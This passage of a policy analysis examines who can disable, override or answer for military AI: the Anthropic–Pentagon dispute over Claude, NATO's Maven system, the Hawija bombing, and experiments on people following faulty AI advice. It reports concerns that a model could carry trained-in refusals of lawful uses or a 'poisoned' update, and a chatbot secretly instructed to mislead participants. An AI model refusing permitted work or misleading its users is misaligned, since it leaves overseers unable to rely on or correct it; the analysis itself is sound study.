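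The clause is also ambiguous. In the memorandum, the approval condition comes directly after "materially modify" and could apply only to that act. In that case, no supplier could hold a power to disable the system, even with permission. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), supports the more natural reading, that approval can cover all of these acts, and requires the approval to come first.

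Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, calls this a rule against "kill switches" in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz. Nguyen thinks the rule settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides its lawful uses. He would leave that decision to Congress.

Even the memorandum's rules on control have gaps. Suppose Palantir's engineers discover overnight that a new release puts some targets several hundred metres from their true positions. For an ordinary customer, they might return to the previous release at once and explain later. Under section 2(c) they need approval from "the Federal Government", but the memorandum doesn't name the official who gives it or set a deadline for an answer. It also doesn't require the company to report the fault. Requiring approval makes sense, because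 a supplier that changed the map during an attack could also get people killed. A contract could deal with this by approving a few emergency measures in advance, such as a warning on every user's screen. The memorandum permits such a term but doesn't require it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers, which might at least mean the government is told about the fault.

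The clause also leaves unclear whether a supplier's inaction counts as "preventing use". A company that lets a licence lapse, or declines to provide a new model, may leave the forces without a tool they depend on. If a model already refused some requests when the government tested and accepted it, the government arguably approved those refusals, at least if the testers found them.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

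The clause followed months of argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting it on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on a model already in use.

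Two incidents made Pentagon officials suspect that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company offered to consider exceptions if officials called it in real time. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion, Michael wrote that the question left him with "material doubts" about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did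 not object to that use.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the company is both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered the phase-out on 27 February. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products.

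Civilian agencies cut off Claude much faster than the Pentagon did. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government, announced that it was immediately suspending Anthropic's models on its shared platform, and by the end of the next week Treasury staff could no longer use them. Removing Claude was more complicated for the Pentagon. It kept using Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Claude was Maven's language model at the time, so the Pentagon was presumably using it partly through Maven. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He didn't mention Maven, but his answer suggests that Claude no longer does targeting work there.

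The Pentagon has a serious argument that doesn't depend on the supplier having a remote switch. Commanders need to know before an operation that a tool will do what they ask. A supplier that trains the model and objects to some lawful uses can build its objections into the next version, and testers may not find a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. The armed forces can't avoid the problem by keeping an old version forever, because their enemies will have newer ones. The argument is also democratic, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not a company's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the operational case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool the forces rely on.

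Anthropic answers that it told the Pentagon its limits before the Pentagon relied on it. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and its staff know how the model fails. The Pentagon was free to buy another product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Every AI supplier trains its next model, so by the Pentagon's reasoning they all have the same power. The department also tests new versions before using them.

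### How the courts ruled

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most points on 27 August 2026. One of the two laws, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms was not such sabotage or subversion, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that the government had changed its explanation. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well "shut off" Claude before or during an operation. A week later his second declaration discussed only updates, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They were now worried about a "poisoned" new version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was more likely than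 other vendors to supply one.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation directly and upheld the designation 2-1 on 25 September. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can manipulate a product with good intentions, and that training restrictions into Claude was enough. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system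 might "fail to engage". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat itself.

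Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model, so they disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. They differed mainly over whether influence on the next version counts as a security risk under the law each applied, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The majority's evidence of actual refusals looks weak for Maven if it rests mainly on the CDC episode, which involved a different version of Claude. But the majority's point about future versions does not depend on that episode.

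The appeals ruling could also discourage suppliers from keeping any way to correct a system in an emergency. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the government could now designate a software-as-a-service company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or a developer because it can push updates. Cameron Stanley describes Maven as software-as-a-service. Nobody has proposed designating Palantir, but a cautious supplier might give up the ability to withdraw a faulty release to avoid being accused of holding a veto.

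Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor. It also challenged the lack of advance notice and said the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, as it had in three earlier disputes over executive power. Unless the full court takes the case and reverses the panel, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence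 work.

### Replaceable models under state control

A supplier's refusal would matter much less if no single model were indispensable. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design based on this idea. It defines "decision sovereignty" as the state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles a task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval. Commercial models would supply analysis in a common format. State-owned software would choose between the models, apply the restrictions, keep the logs and switch to a fallback if one failed. An authorised person would have to approve any output before it could lead to the use of force.

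This would help with some of the problems above. If one model refused a lawful request, the layer could send the request to another. Officials would be more willing to withdraw a faulty model because they could do so without taking the whole system away from its users. NSPM-11 is consistent with this approach, since it gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt models from several vendors.

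A spare model is useful only if somebody has already connected, secured and tested it, which Michael said was slow work on classified systems. Staff who switch in the middle of an operation will be using a model whose mistakes they don't yet know. The same false feed may also mislead both models. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no experiment. They also withhold the methods behind the design as trade secrets, so other engineers can't check from the paper how well the design would work.

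Maven presents a more basic difficulty, because much of the work that Wei and Shu would give to the state's own layer, such as combining the outputs and passing them on for approval, happens in Palantir's platform. Replacing Claude with another company's model would not end the dependence on Palantir, and replacing the platform would be a far larger job. Wei and Shu also assign control to "the state" or an authorised military institution, without saying which official could order every command onto the fallback.

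## When allies share a system, who may stop it and who answers for its errors?

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense can settle a dispute between a commander and an official over whether to turn Maven off. An alliance has no one with that authority. Each member can keep its own forces from acting on a shared system's recommendations, but it can't switch the system off for the others. If an error kills civilians, the country that dropped the bomb is the easiest to hold responsible, and the countries that supplied the bad data or the faulty model may escape responsibility.

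### What a multinational commander may order

In NATO's terms, a country that lends troops to the alliance always keeps "full command" of them, which covers every aspect of their operations and administration. It gives a multinational commander a narrower power, usually "operational control", through a formal step called a transfer of authority. The commander can then assign those troops to tasks within an agreed mission, area and period, but their own government can still withdraw them.

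The Netherlands made such a transfer in 2014, when it sent F-16 fighters to join Operation Inherent Resolve, the US-led campaign against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. The Dutch chief of defence transferred authority over the aircraft to the coalition's air commander on 3 October, according to the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), a Dutch commission that investigated one of the bombings that followed. The coalition's air operations centre in Qatar then directed the F-16s' missions. But the Dutch government had its own rules on the use of force, and the coalition could not order Dutch pilots to break them.

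Such a national restriction is called a caveat. It may limit which tasks and weapons troops accept, or where they go, as when Germany kept most of its soldiers in northern Afghanistan. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme at Utrecht University, describes the result as a "complex patchwork of overlapping but differing missions". Multinational commanders tend to dislike caveats, which make a force harder to use as a whole. A country could presumably apply a caveat to software too, for example by forbidding its pilots to attack anything that only an AI model had identified.

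### The red card holder

In air campaigns, an officer called the red card holder applies these national rules to each strike and can refuse a mission on behalf of one country. Jacobsen and Andersen (2019), in *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare*, trace the practice through two decades of NATO and US-led campaigns. When a central headquarters assigns a target to a country's jet, that country's red card team must approve the target before the jet strikes. Britain kept similar control at the centre in Qatar. Modu, a Royal Air Force lawyer who served there, explains in *Extraordinary day in the life of…* that British staff controlled British air operations over Iraq and Syria.

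The Dutch red card holder was formally the commander of the F-16 detachment in Jordan, who delegated the job to pilots at the Qatar centre. The pilots checked each proposed strike against the law of armed conflict and the Dutch rules, and could ask for changes, such as a different time of day. They could accept a strike on their own if the coalition's estimate predicted damage to buildings but no civilian deaths. Above that level they had to refuse or consult their superiors, and if they had doubts they had to ask The Hague.

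Most refusals came early and informally. The commission found no sign that a Dutch officer had ever used a red card during an attack, but the red card holders sometimes said no when planners first approached them. After consulting The Hague, they declined to bomb a chlorine gas plant because civilians might die.

That decision bound only Dutch aircraft, so the coalition could still offer the plant to another member. Similarly, an officer who refused to act on a false detection in a shared system like Maven would protect only their own country's pilots. The detection would stay on the common map, and the model that produced it would keep scanning new images. To protect everyone else, the officer would have to persuade whoever runs the system to delete the target or withdraw the model. A red card is an override by one country, or a local stop if that country refuses everything the system recommends.

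A refusal may also fail to warn other members about bad data, because they may assume it reflects political concerns in the refusing country's capital. A Danish officer told the commission that Denmark's refusals in Qatar were usually due to poor data instead. Denmark had an intelligence officer at the centre from the start, who rejected targets on those grounds. The other air forces would have wanted to know this, since they might be offered the same target next.

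### NATO's own Maven

NATO has its own version of Maven, called MSS NATO. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and supports the alliance's technology, finalised the purchase from Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to its announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters in Belgium (SHAPE), uses the system. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that NATO was committing itself to American software during disputes with Washington over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

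*The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, published by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in August 2025, described the software as "developed, delivered and implemented" by Palantir and deployed across Allied Command Operations. The centre was preparing to use the software in the large exercises it directs. Janes quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying his colleagues were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He also urged care over how the system takes in and gives out data.

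NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Its "governability" principle, which closely resembles the Pentagon's "governable" principle, requires that people be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as "disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. Another principle requires clear human responsibility for AI applications. Neither assigns these duties to a particular post. NATO set up its Data and AI Review Board to help members put the principles into practice and to develop standards, so the board is unlikely to handle urgent errors such as a false target.

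NATO does not appear to have published who may suspend MSS NATO, but the ordinary powers of its officials and bodies suggest several candidates. The most obvious is the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads Allied Command Operations and can order its headquarters to stop using the system. Those headquarters are the main users, so such an order would come close to stopping its use altogether. The supreme commander is by tradition an American general who also leads US European Command. The same person could therefore order forces under their command in Europe to stop using both NATO's Maven and the American one, though this would take two orders through separate chains of command.

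NCIA could presumably block access or disable a function by technical means, but it exists to serve the commands that use its systems, so it would probably want their agreement first. NATO's security authorities approve systems that handle classified information and could withdraw that approval, but like their American counterparts, they are mainly concerned with security.

The North Atlantic Council is above them all. Every ally has a seat there, and decisions need consensus. An ally can use the red card to keep its own aircraft on the ground, but in the Council one ally could keep the system running by refusing to agree to a stop. A country that distrusted MSS NATO and couldn't convince the others could only order its forces not to act on the system's output or withhold its own data, and withholding data would make the common picture worse for everyone else.

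### What happened when the United States stopped sharing with Ukraine

A partner that supplies most of the information can also withdraw it. On 5 March 2025 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. President Trump and President Zelensky had quarrelled publicly in the White House five days earlier. The satellite company Maxar then confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to images they received through an American government programme managed by NGA. Press reports at the time said Washington had also told allies not to pass on American intelligence. The pause ended on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

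Ukraine is not a NATO member, and the pause was meant as political pressure, not as a response to a fault. US forces had reportedly used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the results to Ukraine, which did not run the system itself. The satellites and servers kept working during the pause, but Ukraine lost permission to use what they produced. It still had its own drones and some European intelligence, and France said publicly that it continued to share its own. Ukrainian troops were losing ground in Russia's Kursk region that week, but a Russian offensive was already under way there, so it is hard to tell how much the pause contributed.

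Washington could similarly degrade NATO's Maven by withholding US intelligence feeds, without touching the servers in Belgium. The map would still load but show less, and a headquarters might not immediately know which blank areas were empty of enemy forces and which had lost coverage. The supplier clause in the White House memorandum NSPM-11 would not help NATO, because it protects American agencies from companies. NATO could insist on similar terms in its own contract, but no contract with Palantir can oblige the US government to keep sharing intelligence.

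The same power could be useful in an emergency. If NGA found that one of its feeds was giving false positions, it could cut off every ally at once without waiting for a vote. The allies would still need to know why, so they could recheck any targets they had already taken from that feed.

### How international law divides responsibility

Suppose country A supplies satellite images to a shared system. Country B supplies an image model, which misclassifies a bus depot as a missile store. An alliance headquarters recommends the depot as a target, and country C's aircraft bomb it, killing civilians.

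The main rules on who answers for errors come from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts and governments accept many of its 2001 articles on state responsibility as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. They cover the responsibility of states, which is separate from the criminal liability of individual commanders. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

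Attribution is fairly simple for armed forces and government agencies. Their official acts count as acts of the state, so the bombing is C's act and sharing the images is A's. Supplying the model is B's act if a government agency made it, but a private company's work is usually not attributable to B unless B directed or controlled the work or gave the company governmental powers.

Breach is harder to establish, because an attack that kills civilians can be lawful under the law of armed conflict. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If C's officers made every reasonable check and were still deceived, C may have broken no rule.

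Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help if it knew the circumstances of the act and if the act would also have been wrongful had it acted itself. Under the Commission's commentary, the helper must also intend to facilitate the act. Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge alone should be enough. Either way, A and B are unlikely to be responsible under Article 16 for a mistake they didn't know about.

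Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold each of them responsible for it. The injured state can't recover more than its total loss, and a state that pays may try to recover a share from the others. This could apply if A and C had planned the bombing together. But Article 47 applies only when other rules already make several states responsible, so it can't make A responsible on its own.

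The Commission adopted parallel articles for international organisations in 2011. Governments and courts have less experience with them, and the Commission acknowledged that some went beyond settled law. If a state places troops at an organisation's disposal, the organisation is responsible for conduct over which it has effective control. Other articles mirror the rules on assistance and shared responsibility. An organisation may also be responsible if it gets around its obligations by authorising its members to do what it may not do itself. An earlier draft also covered recommendations, but the Commission removed them. Their removal favours the headquarters in the example, which only recommended the depot.

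Courts have disagreed about where control lies. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the United Nations, whose Security Council had authorised the mission. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for making three men leave its peacekeepers' compound at Srebrenica in 1995, although the peacekeepers served under the UN. The Dutch court accepted that a state and an organisation could both be responsible for the same conduct. C might therefore be held responsible even though its pilots were flying for the alliance.

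The table applies these rules to four versions of the bus depot bombing. A court could reach different answers on slightly different facts.

| What went wrong | Country C (aircraft) | Countries A and B (data and model) | The alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could reasonably have found the error | Probably not responsible | Probably not responsible | Probably not responsible |
| C skipped a feasible check | Responsible for the attack | Probably not responsible, since they knew of no error | Responsible only if it had effective control or knew enough to count as assisting |
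| B knew that the model confused depots with missile stores but told nobody | Probably not responsible if its own checks were reasonable | B is hard to reach under Article 16, because C committed no wrongful act | Probably not responsible |
| Everyone had received a warning about the model and carried on | Probably responsible | B is possibly responsible for continuing to supply the model, and A for data it knew would feed it | Possibly responsible for assisting |

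The third row is the most troubling. Because C acted reasonably, there is no wrongful act for B to have assisted, even though only B knew about the fault. B might still be responsible if it broke an obligation of its own. If B's officers helped to plan the attack, they had to take precautions themselves. The Geneva Conventions also require states to "ensure respect" for the rules, and some lawyers think this obliges a country not to supply tools it knows to be dangerous to civilians. How far that duty extends is disputed.

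The fourth row suggests a practical reason to circulate warnings about faults. After a warning, no member can easily claim that it was reasonable to trust the model, so a country worried about its legal position might prefer not to look for faults or hear about them. Some lawyers would treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove.

### The bombing of Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, destroying or damaging many buildings, including homes. The commission concluded that at least 70 civilians died, while *Committee Sorgdrager*, by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did research in the town, puts the number at 85 or more. The Dutch were in much the same position as country C, relying on a target that others had found and assessed, although no AI decision aid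 was at issue.

American analysts located the factory in December 2014. A targeting cell in Virginia studied the site, which had residential areas around it. US Central Command's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, the American military inquiry, records that the CIA, based on four human sources, agreed the site probably belonged to ISIS. The agency also noted a potential for collateral damage, which according to the Dutch commission referred to the neighbourhood next door.

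The planners first proposed five heavy bombs. They estimated that these would kill civilians, so they switched to one heavy bomb and five smaller precision bombs. They estimated that the new plan would kill one civilian, a guard, by day and nobody at night. But their method calculated only the effects of the coalition's own bombs, and the commander was expected to consider from experience whether material already on the site would explode. Coalition staff had detected homemade explosives there about six times in April and May but had not recorded the quantity.

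An American general approved the target on 29 May. In the coalition, only the United States and the Netherlands had the smaller bombs, and the Americans were probably busy with other strikes in Syria. The formal request reached the Dutch red card holders on 31 May, two days before the attack. They asked the Americans to move the attack from nine in the evening to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets, and the Americans agreed.

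After that the Dutch had little chance to stop it. During a planned strike like this one, the red card holder at the centre only watched. Pilots on such missions usually released their bombs from too far away to see whether civilians were nearby. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, wrongly told parliament that the pilot could have called off the attack.

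### What the Dutch could have known

The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija found that the Dutch had relied entirely on American intelligence and could barely assess it themselves. Much of it was restricted to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Dutch red card holders saw a limited part of it, only at the approval stage, and didn't see the CIA's comment. The Americans blacked out that comment in the inquiry report they sent to The Hague in January 2016, and the Dutch ministry first read the comment in a version released under American freedom of information law. The commission saw this as how coalitions handle secret intelligence, and rejected the suggestion that the Americans had deliberately hidden a warning.

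The Netherlands had also staffed the Qatar centre badly. Its legal adviser was in Jordan because of the Five Eyes restrictions, which the coalition had partly lifted in February 2015. The ministry decided in May to move the adviser, who started in Qatar only in late June, after the bombing. A Dutch intelligence specialist arrived in mid-2016. The detachment commander left the assessment to the red card holder in Qatar and told the commission that he had trusted the American information completely.

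Whether better staffing would have saved anyone is less clear. The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) quotes the commission's main conclusion that the intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives. A Dutch analyst might have asked how much was there, but nobody seems to have had the answer. The cabinet accepted that it had taken more risk than necessary, and noted that the commission had not concluded that the outcome would have been different.

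Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports from declassified Dutch documents that the red card holder knew before the strike that the damage might exceed the estimate. Airwars also reported that another ally had refused the mission. The commission found no evidence of a refusal and thought it implausible, since only the Americans and the Dutch had the chosen bombs. One red card holder suggested that some countries might have asked for a smaller weapon at an earlier meeting. If they did, their request improved the plan but left so little trace that investigators couldn't establish years later whether anyone had made it.

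### Who has answered for it

The Dutch ministry was slow to admit what had happened. The day after the attack, the detachment commander ticked "no" on a form asking about suspected civilian harm because he had seen no "hard evidence", according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). Three weeks later, the government told parliament that it knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch air strikes in Iraq. The public learned of the Dutch role only in October 2019, from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC.

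In 2020 the defence minister told parliament that experts had assessed the risk of secondary explosions before the attack, but the commission found no evidence of such an assessment. In March 2025, two months after the commission reported, the ministry announced that it had found a video of the aftermath, which it had previously said was recorded over. The footage showed that the bombing had wiped out the industrial area. The commission prepared an addendum, which the Dutch lower house debated in 2026, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*.

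Survivors and relatives of the dead are suing the Dutch state in The Hague. After a hearing in October 2023, the court gave a preliminary ruling. PAX, an advocacy group, welcomed the court's suggestion that the state should produce the documents needed to reconstruct the decision, and interpreted the preliminary ruling as a sign that the Netherlands could no longer pass responsibility to its allies. The case was still pending on 13 July 2026, according to a Dutch Ministry of Defence memo (2026). The commission left the question of lawfulness to the court.

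The state argues that the attack complied with the law of armed conflict, and the American inquiry likewise found that the military leadership had met its legal obligations. The Dutch government has nevertheless apologised. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told victims' families and officials in Kirkuk that the error was "based on inaccurate intelligence". The apology is legally consistent with the state's defence, because a country can regret a mistake and still argue that it was a reasonable one. For the claimants, though, this means that the Dutch may escape liability because they trusted somebody else's information.

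The Netherlands has compensated the town of Hawija rather than individual victims, spending about €4.4 million on reconstruction projects. The commission judged this too little and too late. In written questions in the Tweede Kamer (2026), members referred to a further €10 million for the community and asked why Hawija's victims should get less than those of another Dutch bombing. In March 2016, Dutch F-16s bombed homes at a university complex in Mosul because American intelligence had wrongly identified it as an ISIS site. The strike killed seven civilians. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm representing the families, the ministry apologised in March 2026 and offered to compensate them (*Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*). In both cases the Netherlands has faced the claims, although the faulty intelligence was American. The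 United States would normally be immune from such a suit in a Dutch court.

### From a veto to an approval

The Dutch cabinet says that a "National Approval Authority" must now approve each coalition strike in which the Netherlands takes part, whereas the red card holder could only block one. This matters most when people are busy, because a strike nobody has examined no longer goes ahead by default. The approving officer will have at least a lawyer and an intelligence specialist to help. The Netherlands also wants its regular partners to agree before an operation on how they will share intelligence and report civilian harm.

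In a separate investigation described by Just Security, a committee of Dutch defence staff recommended that planners consider the risks of depending on partners' intelligence and the time between the last intelligence update and the use of weapons. Both recommendations would suit a shared AI decision aid. A national officer could ask how old the image behind a detection was, how often the model had been wrong about similar detections, and whether another country had already rejected the target.

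The officer may not get the answers, because a country that supplies a model may keep its training data and error rates secret for the same reasons that the Five Eyes protect their sources. The Dutch cabinet expects to remain dependent on partners' intelligence to some extent, and says the approval team's position will depend partly on what those partners will allow.

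## Can the people with authority to override use it in time?

People with the authority to override an AI system often can't use it in time. They need time and some reason to doubt the system's output, and a fast shared system may give them neither. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air defence system had the authority to hold their fire but still shot down two friendly aircraft. Recent experiments suggest that military training helps people resist wrong advice, but the participants were cadets and civilians, not serving officers working with a system like Maven.

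### What a real override needs

An override depends on five conditions, and sharing a system can help or hinder each of them.

| Condition | How sharing can help | How sharing can hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | More people see each output | A fault that affects everyone looks normal, and each headquarters may assume that another has checked |
| Information from outside the system | Users can see data from sensors they don't own | Several agencies may repeat one source without realising it |
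| Time | Warnings spread quickly | False targets spread just as quickly, and somebody else may act first |
| Permission | A central official can correct the output for everyone | A user may reject a target but be unable to take it off the common map |
| A workable alternative | Another command may lend staff or sensors | If the shared tool fails, every command loses it at once |

Outside information is the easiest of these to misjudge. Suppose an image model mistakes one bus in ten for a missile launcher. If a second model made mistakes equally often but independently, both would be wrong about only one bus in a hundred. But if two headquarters rely on the same model's detection, they will both be wrong about one bus in ten. An officer who hears from both headquarters may believe that two sources have confirmed the target.

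According to NDTV, the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 says AI may help confirm a target by quickly comparing data from several platforms. That would be valuable if the platforms had different sensors, but if they all passed on the same detection from NGA's image model, their agreement would add no further evidence about the target.

Users may not be able to tell which of these has happened. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the source. Keating also reports that, since the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, Palantir has upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence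 again before it makes a recommendation. This may catch old data, but it still doesn't give users a source outside the system to check against.

In a long campaign, people may also have too little time or freedom to use an override. During Operation Epic Fury, US forces struck a target in Iran about every four minutes on average, though many teams shared the work. A former senior military official says in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that commanders start demanding new targets after about two weeks, when they have used up the prepared list. An analyst may have formal permission to reject a doubtful target and still feel strong pressure to accept it.

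### How often people reject wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the experiment closest to military practice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft were friendly from the shape of their wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some of the recommendations wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 and who, like the cadets, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

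The cadets did better than the public in the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to get the answer. They had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also changed more of their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. If serving officers behave similarly, telling Maven's users how each model performed in tests might be an easy way to improve their judgement.

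Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This figure may overstate distrust, because the counts suggest that it includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change. Still, rejecting good advice can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

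The low figure for the cadets may not apply to a targeting cell. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven analyst often sees the model's detection first. The experiment also couldn't test what people do when an aid misses something and gives no alert. Experienced analysts, though, know their subject far better than cadets who have just learned to tell two wing shapes apart.

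Civilians who consulted a chatbot were much more easily misled. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people solved puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Most could ask a chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

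In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. The difference between 71% and 32% is large by the usual standards of psychology (a Cohen's h of 0.81). People consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles, and they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time when they consulted it. People with a chatbot were also 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

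Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The participants didn't know which answers were wrong when they submitted them, so Defense One overstated the evidence when it reported that users followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed faulty advice about as often as people with unlimited time, 72% against 75%. But the time limit made it much harder to find the right answer after rejecting the advice. People who consulted a faulty chatbot under time pressure rejected its answer and found the right one in only 6% of cases. An officer with a minute to decide could likewise doubt a target without having time to find out what it is.

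In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice they received, compared with 20% for participants without these incentives. This is encouraging, but a targeting cell may wait months to learn whether it was right, or never find out. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, reported by Military Times, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment urged the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. For these checks to serve as feedback, users would also need to see the results.

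These puzzles are a poor stand-in for targeting. The participants had no training for the task, no colleagues to ask and little to lose, so the 80% figure almost certainly doesn't apply to a military staff. The chatbot was also wrong far more often than anyone would accept in a fielded system, but a more reliable aid might not make people more careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

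### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

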